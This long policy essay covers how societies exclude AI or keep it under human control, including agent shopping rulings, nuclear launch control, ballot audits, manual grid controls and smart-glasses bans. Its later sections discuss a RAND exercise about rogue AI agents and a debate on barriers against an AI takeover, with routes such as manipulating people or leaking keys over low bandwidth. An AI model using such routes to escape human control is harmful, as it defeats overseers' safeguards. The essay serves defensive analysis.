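*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as saying that, in ruling for Perplexity, they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents or deciding whether the company might be liable on other grounds. In comments on the article, the law professor Eric Goldman adds that a company whose software does more of the work itself might count as the one accessing the site. He also asks whether Amazon could now sue its own customers. He sees a conflict between Amazon's clearly stated wishes and the serious legal trouble people could face if they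 had to check the terms of every site they visit.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, calling Perplexity's assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so Perplexity can keep shopping for its users while the lawsuit returns to the district court. Under the August ruling, Amazon can still forbid agents in its terms of service, but to enforce such a ban it has to identify the customers who use them.

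## Weapons, votes and machinery kept under manual control

While website owners usually want to stop AI from reading something, people who run missiles, elections or power stations mainly want to stop it from acting. They can require a physical act that software cannot perform, such as turning a key. They can also let software do the work but keep a separate physical record so people can catch a wrong result.

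### The decision to launch

To launch a US Minuteman missile, two officers in an underground control centre must turn their keys at the same moment, and a second crew at another centre must normally do the same. An AI could not launch one without persuading several people to help.

Each government chooses such arrangements for itself. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania research centre Perry World House, observes that governments find it easy to disavow an AI that launches weapons on its own but have made no formal commitment against one.

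Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known statement on the subject when they met in Lima on November 16, 2024. According to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called it the first such statement by the two countries. The statement was a small shift for China. Two months earlier, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*, it had stayed out of a similar non-binding pledge that 60 countries adopted in Seoul.

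The Lima statement has no legal force. It is one sentence in an account of a meeting, and it doesn't define human control or provide for inspections. Even a treaty would be hard to verify, because analysts can count missile silos in satellite images but can't see what software a command centre is running.

Congress passed a law on the subject a month later. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This means a person has to act, and failing to object isn't enough. The section sets no penalty and creates no inspector.

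In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter rule in its draft of the next defence bill. It would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would also make commanders responsible for any lethal force that AI applies.

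The committee voted 18 to 9 to send the bill to the full Senate (Small Wars Journal, 2026). President Donald Trump had taken the opposite approach to military AI in general on June 5, when he told the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to update its policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

Trump then reached an understanding with Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. The public account comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who is quoted describing it in two ways in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, which would allow AI to start minor ones. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed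 to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

At the same summit, the US, China and Russia promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. Russian President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Warning and analysis before the decision

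A president can keep sole control of the launch decision and still rely on an AI's warning that missiles are coming. The Lima statement covers only the decision. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes a broader promise by France and the UK to keep human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" the decision. Informing the decision includes warning and analysis.

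Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues proposed almost the same wording for US law in 2024 (Congressional Record, 2024). Congress instead enacted Section 1638, which covers only the execution of a president's decisions and supports using AI in early warning networks. Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the section, interprets it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as permitting AI in early warning while leaving final authorisation to people. The Senate committee's 2026 draft has a similar gap, omitting the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

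Some invented numbers show how much can depend on the warning. Suppose a system never misses a real attack, but has a one in a thousand chance of raising a false alarm on any day without one. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, the chance that an alarm is real is

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.999999 × 0.001),

or about 0.1%. An AI that cut false alarms tenfold would raise this to only about 1%. During a crisis in which officials put the chance of an attack that day at 1%, an alarm from the original system would have a 91% chance of being real. Leaders are therefore most likely to believe a false alarm when believing it would do the most harm.

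A person can correct such an error if they have other evidence. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were approaching, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. Petrov later said that a real first strike would have involved far more missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed the attack. If one AI had merged the satellite and radar data into a single verdict, an officer in Petrov's position would have had much less evidence to check it against.

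Governments that want AI in warning systems have a reasonable case, because better analysis could prevent some false alarms and give leaders more time to think. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singaporean research school RSIS, gives reasons for doubt. There is little real data for training or testing such a system, so good results in simulations may not carry over to a crisis. An adversary might corrupt the training data so that the AI ignores a particular threat, possibly without anyone noticing until a crisis. Officials under pressure may also defer to the AI's recommendation because it looks objective.

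These disagreements were visible in the vote on UN resolution 80/23 on December 1, 2025. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including any AI in them. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but it isn't binding and no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

The US, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for these systems, and Russia thought the debate premature. Supporters of the text worry that false data could lead to a hasty launch, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The nuclear powers seem willing to keep AI away from the launch order, but several clearly want the option of using it in the steps before that.

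### Paper ballots

Elections use the second approach, in which software does the work and people check it. American ballots often have dozens of contests, and research on recounts has found that scanners, on average, count them more accurately than people do. Banning software from the count would probably make it slower and less accurate.

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, propose a standard that lets voting systems use software without trusting it. A system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software, whether accidental or malicious, cannot cause an undetectable change in an election's outcome. The software may be faulty, as long as evidence of any wrong outcome survives outside it. A stronger version of the standard also requires that officials be able to correct the outcome without rerunning the election.

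Scanned paper ballots are the standard example, and *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) uses them too. Voters mark the paper, a scanner counts it, and officials keep it. An AI that took over the scanner could report any total, but the marks on the paper would stay the same. With a paperless touchscreen machine, the only record of the vote is what the software stored, so a recount just repeats the software's total.

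The paper helps only if somebody looks at it, though they needn't look at all of it. Suppose a scanner reports that one of two candidates won by 2 percentage points. If that candidate didn't really win, the scanner must have misread at least 1% of the ballots, because switching one vote changes the gap by two. Auditors now draw n ballots at random and compare each one with the scanner's record of it. The chance that they find no misread ballot is at most about

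(1 − 0.01)^n,

which is 5% for 300 ballots. With a reported margin of 0.2 points they would need about 3,000. The number depends on the margin and hardly at all on how many people voted, so it is much the same for a county and a large state.

Risk-limiting audits work on this principle, with rules for enlarging the sample, up to a full hand count, if discrepancies turn up. Colorado held the first statewide one in 2017. Officials there roll dice in public to choose the ballots, so an attacker can't know in advance which ones will be checked. A more capable AI would have no advantage here as long as it couldn't predict the dice and nobody had tampered with the paper ballots.

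Before the 2024 presidential election, Jen Easterly, then director of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, said that over 97% of registered US voters lived in places where votes leave a paper record. Louisiana was the main exception. Paper records can confirm a result only if someone checks them, and while most states require some check after an election, only a few require a risk-limiting audit.

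In 2020, Georgia officials counted all of the state's roughly five million presidential ballots by hand. The count confirmed the winner. It also found more than 2,500 ballots in Floyd County that staff had failed to scan, a mistake that the scanners' totals could not have revealed.

Paper ballots are vulnerable when a machine marks them for the voter. If it prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, every later audit will confirm the error. Matthew Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in 2020 with machines that changed one vote on each printout. Only 6.6% of participants who weren't prompted to check their printouts reported the error to a poll worker. Voters who cannot mark a ballot by hand rely on these machines, so the usual advice is to let everyone else use a pen.

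### Closing the breakers in Ukraine

On December 23, 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. According to an alert from the US Department of Homeland Security, based on interviews with company staff, the intruders reached the control computers remotely and opened circuit breakers. They also disabled equipment the companies needed to restore power from their control rooms.

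Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours, although the companies were still working under constraints two months later. The attackers had damaged the remote controls, but the breakers still had a manual mode and the crews knew how to use it.

Other grids might have fared worse in a similar attack. Zetter, writing in Wired in 2016, reported that many American power systems lacked manual backups. The Ukrainian attack helped persuade Congress to pass the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in December 2019, which set up a pilot programme to study replacing some digital controls with analogue devices and manual procedures.

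### The key in the Saudi plant

The 2017 attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant targeted its safety system, a separate set of controllers that shuts the plant down if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. Each controller had a physical key switch. The controller should refuse changes to its program when the key is in the "run" position, and it accepts them when the key is in the "program" position. Schneider Electric, the manufacturer, reported that the key was in the program position at the time, contrary to its guidance for normal operation.

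The malware, known as Triton, was meant to let the plant run unsafely while everything appeared normal, according to an indictment that the US Justice Department unsealed in 2022. It caused a fault instead, and the controllers shut the plant down twice. Nobody was hurt. Unlike Stuxnet, which had sabotaged machinery, Triton targeted the equipment that protects people when machinery fails.

Turning the key would have been easy and would have seriously obstructed the attack. But an engineer who has to change the program next week may well find it convenient to leave the key where it is. The switch was also weaker than a break in a wire, because the controller's software read its position and acted on it. The US government's analysis found that Triton, once installed, could keep working whatever position the key was in, so the key had to be in the right position before the attack.

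### Rogue agents in a RAND exercise

The attackers in Ukraine and Saudi Arabia were people, but the research organisation RAND has run exercises about an attack by AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played senior US national security officials advising the president during a global cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controlled.

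They first struggled to work out who was responsible, since the right response to China, to terrorists and to a rogue AI would be very different. Many thought that existing capabilities were inadequate, and that if an AI was responsible, it might have spread across too many systems for any response to work well. They wanted preparations made in advance, and their three priorities were more resilient infrastructure, faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, and a detailed response plan.

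The exercise is evidence of what informed people would want in such a crisis, but much weaker evidence of what an AI could do, because RAND wrote the scenario and decided in advance how far the agents had spread. Still, manual controls fit the participants' problem unusually well, because a crew can close a breaker by hand before anyone has worked out who opened it.

Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that people don't need to outsmart a superintelligent system if they build infrastructure around physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around. One example is an energy system with a rapid physical shutdown that only humans control. Gruetzemacher also argues that building resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development, because it can begin without anyone agreeing to a pause.

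### Lost skills, slow responses and missing manual modes

A manual mode is of little use without people who can operate it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice, then returns control to them when something unusual has happened and the job is at its hardest.

Some skills fade faster than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, but they had more trouble with mental work such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display.

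In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth of the relevant kind in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else, such as a change in the patients, may explain part of the drop. Still, it suggests that doctors can get worse at finding growths unaided within a few months of starting to use AI.

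Regular drills would help, but a utility has to pay for them, and taking a working substation off automatic control risks a mistake. Gruetzemacher counts the loss of skills as one way people could lose control of AI even if it isn't hostile, since a society that could no longer run its infrastructure without AI might be unable to switch the AI off.

Speed is a harder limit on manual control. Six hours was a good result in Ukraine, but equipment that protects a power line from a short circuit has to act in about a tenth of a second, which is too fast for a person but doesn't require AI. Fuses and spring-loaded relief valves act automatically without software, so engineers can keep AI out of some very fast functions without relying on a person. These devices can only do one simple thing, usually stop something. For failures that develop faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher recommends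 broader automatic circuit breakers, modelled on stock exchange trading halts. If those run on software, their owners have to trust it.

A shutdown can also be dangerous. Gruetzemacher warns that a large enough power shutdown could cut off life-support equipment, and argues for preparing food, medicine and backup power beforehand, partly because officials will hesitate to order a shutdown they expect to be catastrophic.

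Some machines have no manual mode. Certain fighter aircraft are aerodynamically unstable by design, and a pilot cannot keep them in the air without constant corrections from a computer. The inverters that connect a solar farm to the grid switch current thousands of times a second under software control. A technician can disconnect an inverter with a handle, but nobody can do the switching by hand. An operator who stops trusting the software must either run it anyway or go without the electricity.

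## Places that ban AI devices by rule

A court or school that distrusts AI devices can exclude them more easily than an electricity company can exclude software it distrusts, because the court or school can do without them. It can forbid people to bring them in, which requires no special building, so the ban is cheap and quick to introduce. The ban works only if visitors obey it or somebody catches those who don't.

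### AI-free sanctuaries

A 2023 essay in The Conversation called for "AI-free sanctuaries" while the EU was still drafting its AI Act. The idea came from Shoshana Zuboff, a critic of companies that profit from personal data. She recalls the churches and monasteries where oppressed people once found refuge, and argues that strong regulation should create a similar refuge from digital surveillance.

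The essay proposes four provisional rights:

- People may opt out of AI in sensitive areas of life, for as long as they choose.
- Nobody suffers economically or socially for opting out.
- A human being makes the final decision about a person.
- Public authorities decide which areas, such as education and health, and which groups, such as children, should have little or no exposure to intrusive AI.

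Despite the name, the author does not want to prohibit AI in general, and an opt-out could still leave "a moderate interference". But the essay would ban AI that analyses applicants' faces in job interviews, because such systems tend to favour people from privileged backgrounds. It would also ban AI-powered search engines, and that ban would be far more disruptive now than in 2023.

An opt-out works for a patient who wants a doctor to make the final decision about treatment. It works badly against recording, because someone in a waiting room cannot opt out of a stranger's camera unless the stranger is required to cooperate. Banning the device protects everyone in the room but also takes it away from people who rely on it.

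Political support for such rules can also fade. Between 2019 and 2021, about a dozen US cities restricted or banned police use of facial recognition. According to the essay, many cities have been backing away from these rules since 2022 because people believed crime was rising.

### The smart-glasses rules of 2026

Most of the new bans concern smart glasses, which look like ordinary glasses but contain cameras, microphones and speakers. Meta's Ray-Bans are the best known. Task & Purpose's *Air Force bans smart glasses for troops in uniform* reports that Meta enabled AI features on them by default, which lets the glasses analyse photos and videos and store voice recordings until the customer deletes them. One visitor wearing a pair may therefore let an AI observe a room.

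The table shows where the main rules stood on December 5, 2026.

| Place | Legal status | What the rule covers | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York state courts | In force since July 20 | Glasses and headwear that can record sound or video | Uniformed officers at the entrance |
| Courts in England and Wales | In force | Meta smart glasses | Court security officers |
| UK Parliament | Takes effect on December 7 | Wearable devices with cameras | Presumably security staff |
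| Schools in Oslo | In force since August | Smart glasses | Presumably school staff |
| Public gathering places in Norway | Planned, not yet law | AI glasses, in places still to be settled | Nobody yet |
| Australian government workplaces | Under review | Glasses with cameras | Nobody yet |
| US Air Force | In the dress rules since January 9 | Smart glasses worn in uniform | Presumably superiors |

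New York has the strictest of these rules, a ban on smart glasses in its state courts. The ban is meant to stop people from secretly recording proceedings in breach of state law, according to Barry's *Prohibition Against Smart Glasses in Court Facilities* (2026), a memo from the executive director of the state's Office of Court Administration. To enter, visitors must leave their smart glasses with uniformed staff until they go, according to the memo as quoted in Eyecare Business' *Smart Glasses Banned in New York State Courts* (2026). The same rule applies to lawyers, witnesses and court employees. The ban covers more than 1,240 courts, according to The Cat Albany's *New York Courts to Ban Smart Glasses* (2026), and New York is the first state to have one. Philadelphia's courts had already banned smart glasses unless a court authorised them in advance.

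Because the New York rule forbids possession, officers don't have to prove that anyone recorded anything. If a rule forbids only recording, a visitor can claim the camera was off, and staff have to keep watching people instead of checking them once at the door.

Courts in England and Wales banned Meta's glasses because of existing restrictions on filming in court, according to Reuters' *Countries weigh banning smart glasses over privacy concerns* (2026). Taking photographs in court has been a criminal offence there since 1925, so the ban mostly clarifies that existing law covers the glasses. Court security officers can already search visitors.

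The UK Parliament's ban covers any wearable camera, including pin badges and some earphones, but not mobile phones or current smart watches, according to Reuters' *Britain bans smart glasses from parliament* (2026). These exemptions make sense if the aim is to stop covert filming, since people usually notice when someone holds up a phone. But a phone in a pocket can secretly record a conversation, and its owner can have an AI transcribe it later. The ban will therefore reduce the number of hidden cameras in Parliament after December 7 without making it an exclusion zone.

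Oslo banned smart glasses in its schools in August. In October, Norway's government announced that it would ask parliament for a temporary ban in places where the public gathers. The places under consideration include clinics, changing rooms, schools and playgrounds, and possibly parks, beaches, museums and shopping centres, according to ABC News' *Privacy concerns put smart glasses under scrutiny as Norway seeks temporary ban* (2026). People could still use the glasses privately and in some other places. Telecompaper's *Norwegian govt plans interim ban on AI glasses in certain public places* reports that an expert group will advise on permanent rules. In early December, Reuters still described the ban as planned.

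Unlike a school, a beach has no gate or staff who know the children, so if Norway's ban does extend to beaches and parks, enforcement there will probably depend on complaints from people who notice someone filming them.

Australia's government has so far only asked for advice on banning smart glasses. In September, the minister for the public service, Katy Gallagher, asked the Public Service Commission whether to prohibit them in federal workplaces and what exemptions people might need. FBC News reports that the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, wants councils and businesses to take the lead for now because they can set the terms of entry to their premises. Giancaspro reports in *Can Australian businesses legally ban smart glasses?* that an Adelaide café banned the glasses altogether, and that Brisbane City Council banned the use of camera-equipped devices, including phones, to record people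 without consent at public pools. Swimmers in Brisbane can apparently still wear smart glasses, so lifeguards have to work out whether the glasses are recording.

The US Air Force forbids airmen to wear smart glasses "with photo, video or artificial intelligence capabilities" while in uniform. This is one of the few rules that mention AI. Because it regulates dress rather than places, it applies to uniformed airmen off base but not to civilian contractors working beside them. Separate rules already keep personal electronics out of classified rooms.

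The other US services leave more to local commanders, and the Army is testing Meta's glasses. It wants to use them to record 1,000 hours of vehicle maintenance and train an AI to guide soldiers through repairs. A mechanic might therefore have to wear the glasses in the Army but be forbidden to wear them in the Air Force. Tom's Hardware's *US Air Force bans use of smart glasses among its troops* notes that the Air Force has over 300,000 active-duty members. If only 1% of them owned a pair, commanders would have to deal with more than 3,000 wearable cameras.

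### The fitness-tracker map

The US military had already learned that harmless-looking gadgets can expose a base. In November 2017, Strava, an app for recording runs and bicycle rides, published a world map of its users' routes, based on about a billion activities. In January 2018, Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that the map revealed American bases in countries such as Syria and Afghanistan. Few local people used the app, so the routes of soldiers jogging around a base showed up as a bright outline on an otherwise dark map.

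Thousands of runs on Strava's map together showed where people lived, exercised and patrolled, though no single soldier's run would have shown much. The map included no names and left out activities that users had marked as private, and nobody had broken into a base or meant to reveal one. This was a failure of "no inference", one of the four promises that might come with an exclusion zone, and it did not require AI.

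In August 2018, the Defense Department prohibited its personnel from using location features on personal or government devices in operational areas. Elsewhere, commanders could decide based on the local threat. Soldiers could keep their watches and phones if they turned the location features off. This was less burdensome than banning the devices but much harder to check, because a watch looks the same whether or not it is recording its position.

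The problem also extends to people such a rule does not cover. In 2024, the French newspaper Le Monde reported that it had traced the movements of several world leaders through their bodyguards' Strava accounts. Some of the bodyguards were US Secret Service agents, who do not work for the Defense Department.

### Recognising the device

New York's officers have to tell smart glasses from ordinary ones, which a large share of visitors wear. Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, notes that Meta has deliberately made the electronics less visible. This improves the design for customers but makes the glasses harder for officers to spot at the door.

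Bans on smart glasses are hard to enforce because officers can confuse them with ordinary glasses. Suppose a courthouse has 5,000 visitors a week, of whom 2,500 wear ordinary glasses and 50 wear smart ones. If officers recognise 90% of the smart glasses, they stop 45 people and miss five. If they also mistake 2% of the ordinary glasses for smart ones, they stop another 50 people. More than half of the 95 people stopped would have done nothing wrong, and about 260 pairs of smart glasses would still get in over a year. Officers could miss fewer by stopping more people, but this would cause longer queues and more arguments.

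Even a few misses matter in a room that no AI should observe, because one recording is enough to give an AI the whole conversation. A rate of 45 out of 50 is therefore too low for a negotiator who needs secrecy, though a court that wants less secret filming can count it as a success.

#### Prescription lenses and disability

Giving up smart glasses can be harder than giving up a camera, because visitors may need the lenses to take part in a hearing. The New York rule covers even smart glasses with prescription lenses, and the New York State Unified Court System's courthouse poster *No Smart Glasses* (2026) tells people who wear them to bring an ordinary pair. This is reasonable for people who know about it and can afford two pairs. Someone who arrives with only the smart pair might have to sit through a hearing unable to read the documents.

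Carrying a spare pair of ordinary glasses does not help people who need the electronics in smart glasses. Ambrose points out that blind and partially sighted people can use smart glasses to identify objects or warn them of hazards. When New York announced its ban, Virtual Reality News reported that the courts had not publicly explained how they would treat visitors with assistive eyewear. US disability law requires state courts to make reasonable adjustments, so officers may have to decide case by case whether to let these visitors keep their glasses.

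From the start, the UK Parliament's ban on smart glasses has allowed it to grant exceptions on medical, accessibility or disability grounds, according to RTL Today's *UK parliament bans smart glasses on its grounds* (2026). Norway is considering exceptions for vulnerable groups, and Rowland has said that disabled people who benefit from the technology should be heard before Australia decides.

An exception to a ban on smart glasses is often the right decision, but it puts a working camera back in the room. Everyone else then has to trust the wearer and the company that receives the data, and even an honest wearer may not know what the glasses send.

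#### Meta's recording light

Most smart glasses have a small light that stays on while they capture video. It is supposed to warn the people being filmed, but some owners of Meta's Ray-Bans deactivated it. In July 2026, Meta made the glasses stop recording if they detect that someone has covered or altered the light. Ambrose acknowledges that there is already a black market for accessories that block the light without being detected.

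The fix probably prevents casual abuse, because the owner now has to look for a special product instead of using whatever is at hand. It does less against someone who plans to film secretly. Meta also chose to add the detection and can remove it. *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* (Constantin, 2026) reports that while Meta was protecting the light on its existing models, it was also testing "super-sensing" glasses that would keep the light off.

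Cheaper smart glasses may have no recording light. On July 28, the Australian discount chain Kmart began selling smart glasses for 89 Australian dollars, a fraction of the price of Meta's, and they sold out across the country in under a week, according to Clayton Utz's *Widespread Wearables*. HRD's *The privacy problem the wearable tech boom could create at work* reports that the Kmart glasses have no visible recording indicator. A security guard who looks for a light like the one on Meta's glasses could not tell whether these were recording.

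Apple has applied for a patent on an indicator that uses sound or vibration instead of light. Only the wearer would feel a vibration. It could alert them if somebody else had taken over their glasses, but it would not warn the person in front of them.

### Bans or existing law

Ambrose's article is the clearest case against banning the glasses. It comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that is partly funded by technology companies and often opposes new technology regulation. Ambrose argues that lawmakers should punish people who misuse recordings, whatever device they use. Anyone can already stream from a phone all day without a warning light, and people once raised similar fears about camera phones and cameras. All 50 US states have laws on recording conversations, many dating from the 1960s.

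Ambrose wants lawmakers to ban accessories that defeat the recording light, just as federal law bans GPS jammers and many states ban covers that hide number plates from toll cameras. Ambrose also wants Congress to pass a general privacy law.

Phones can record too, which is a strong argument against rules like Parliament's that treat them differently from glasses. A law against secret recording would also cover future devices, which a rule written for glasses would miss. And a ban takes translation and navigation away from people who never film anyone.

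The weakness in Ambrose's argument is that victims cannot complain about recordings they do not know about. In *Smart glasses and online safety*, Australia's eSafety Commissioner describes men who film themselves approaching women, most of whom do not realise they are being filmed, and post the results as dating advice. The state laws are also weaker than their number suggests, because most states let people secretly record their own conversations. Even a successful prosecution comes too late for a meeting that depends on secrecy, because the AI has already received the recording.

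New York's ban shows that banning possession of a device can work together with banning recording. The courts already prohibited unauthorised recording, and the search at the door makes that rule easier to enforce. The court administrators evidently thought the existing rules were not enough, since they added a ban on possession. This counts against Ambrose's claim that existing rules are enough, which cites the same courts because they also restrict filming with phones.

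A California bill would have penalised people who used smart glasses to record others without permission in changing rooms, doctors' offices and similar places, without banning the glasses themselves anywhere. The governor vetoed it shortly before Norway announced its plan.

Other critics think banning the glasses from particular premises does too little. TechRadar's *Forget Wetherspoons — patchwork bans won't fix the Meta glasses' privacy crisis* argues this about Britain, where pubs, restaurants, theatres and private clubs have introduced their own bans. A customer protected inside a pub can still be filmed on the pavement outside, and customers may not know which rule applies where.

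Campaigners who take this view want to control the product itself. Dutch consumer and digital rights groups asked a court in late November to halt sales of the glasses. The Australian Greens want to stop imports for 12 months, according to Michael West Media's *‘Compounding harm’*. The Australian regulator wants manufacturers to delay livestreams and disable recording when nobody is wearing the glasses. Rowland has said the government is not considering an import ban, which would affect trade and foreign relations. Sales bans would also leave existing glasses in circulation.

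The objection to patchwork bans is convincing if the aim is to protect people wherever they go, but it matters much less to someone who runs a single exclusion zone. A judge who wants no AI to observe a hearing needs the ban to work in that courtroom, and a ban in the café across the road makes little difference.

### Careless visitors, determined visitors and unfamiliar devices

A rule works best on careless visitors, who would have left the device behind if they had thought about it. New York puts up a poster, searches visitors and gives them somewhere to leave their glasses, so those who forget lose only a few minutes. A café can only put up a sign and hope that the staff notice. Gadgets went undetected for a long time in the US Energy Department's secure areas, which shows that careless people can break even a strict rule when nobody searches them, but most will cooperate once someone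 stops them.

Determined visitors know the rule and intend to break it. A search makes this riskier, and a ban on possession removes the excuse that the camera was off. How much this deters them depends on what they stand to lose. An employee can lose a job. An Australian truck driver was fired for wearing smart glasses at work, and a judge upheld the company's decision that the glasses were a fire risk, according to Information Age's *Australian truck driver fired for wearing smart glasses at work* (2026). A stranger asked to leave a pub loses very little. Neither penalty is likely to stop someone if a government or a rival company is paying them well for the recording.

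Officers miss devices they don't recognise, whether or not the owner is honest. New York's definition covers anything worn on the face or head that can record, so it applies even to products that don't exist yet. If a rule names Meta's glasses instead, people can argue about whether it covers other brands. But a broad definition only gives officers the authority to take a device away. They still have to notice it and know what it can do, which even the owner may not know.

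Approved devices can change too. Parliament has exempted "current versions" of smart watches, presumably because they have no cameras, so its staff will have to distinguish next year's models from this year's on visitors' wrists. Changes made by software updates are even harder to spot. Google added a voice assistant to its Nest alarm after people had installed it, without changing the case, and a company could add recording or AI features to approved glasses in the same way.

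## Whether exclusion holds against an AI more capable than its designers

A courthouse officer can only look for devices that somebody has thought of. Most other boundaries also depend on what their designers expected, and an AI more capable than those designers might find a way through that none of them had imagined. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, argue that reliable barriers may be possible all the same. Their paper for RAND considers the hardest opponent, a superintelligence, which is an AI far beyond human ability. The argument has four premises:

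1. Physics and mathematics limit every intelligence, however capable.
2. Engineers can build barriers that get their strength directly from those limits.
3. An AI that needs human help to pass a barrier may fail to persuade anyone, and may expose itself by trying.
4. If several people have to act together, the AI will very probably fail.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater offer their conclusion as a hypothesis for engineers to test and don't claim that perfect defence is possible. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* is just as cautious. It describes research into which practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligence.

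*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomes the idea but calls the proposed safeguards too weak. RAND does not seem to have replied publicly, though Vermeer and Heitzenrater concede some of the same points in their summary of the paper.

### Limits on any intelligence

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise in general terms. Vermeer and Heitzenrater look for limits in computational complexity (how many steps a problem takes), in information theory, and in what it takes to move things in the physical world.

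Encryption keys are an example of such a limit. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. Physics sets a minimum energy for each irreversible step of a computation. Even at the temperature of outer space, a conventional computer that only counted through all the values would use more energy than 20 billion Suns give off in their lifetimes. A quantum computer could search them in about 2^128 steps, which is still far too many. Trying every key is therefore impractical for any attacker, however intelligent, but an intelligent one would look for a method that avoids doing so.

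Information theory limits how much anyone can learn from an answer. Ten yes-or-no answers from a gatekeeper can convey at most one of 2^10, or 1,024, different messages. RAND's safeguards include limits on bandwidth, the rate at which a connection carries data. The Forum post reasonably objects that an AI may need very little bandwidth. The information limit still holds, but the most important secret in a building may be very short, and 256 yes-or-no answers are enough to give away a 256-bit key.

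The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that AI capabilities are not limited to human level, and expects AI to go quickly from matching people to far surpassing them. This is compatible with RAND's premise, because the laws of physics could set a limit so far above human ability that it would protect very little in practice. The disagreement is therefore about which barriers an AI could not overcome even at that limit.

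Computational complexity may be the least useful of RAND's three kinds of limit. If a problem is "NP-hard", then, on a widely believed conjecture, no program can quickly solve every large case of it. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that this doesn't make any particular case hard, since it may have some regularity that a solver can use. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard, yet in 2006 mathematicians found a route through one set of 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. A general theorem about hardness therefore doesn't show that the particular lock or cipher protecting an exclusion zone is hard to break.

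### From a limit to a working barrier

The second premise is more controversial. Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe a defence in standard security engineering terms. Its primitives are building blocks, such as a metal shield or a cipher, that rely on physics or mathematics. Protocols define how the primitives work together, practices keep the protocols usable, and a threat model specifies what the attacker can do.

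In the paper's example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan wants to intercept. As AIvan gains abilities, from discovering stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob add defences. They move their keys offline, put up radio shielding, adopt ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers, and finally switch to a one-time pad with a truly random key. Each layer makes AIvan use more time, computing power or energy, and makes the defenders more likely to notice the attack.

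Shannon's proof that the one-time pad is secure assumes that AIvan cannot read Alice's copy of the key. Somebody also has to carry a copy to Bob and destroy each part of the key after use. During the Second World War, Soviet staff printed some pad pages twice, which let American and British codebreakers eventually read at least parts of about 3,000 messages.

The Forum post makes similar criticisms of RAND's other safeguards. It calls air gaps "already broken by Stuxnet" and argues that human manipulation can defeat both shielding and cryptography. It also quotes RAND's claim that many existing safeguards against people "might be sufficient to also keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI agent", and replies that human attackers have already beaten many of these measures, so nobody should expect them to stop a superintelligence by default.

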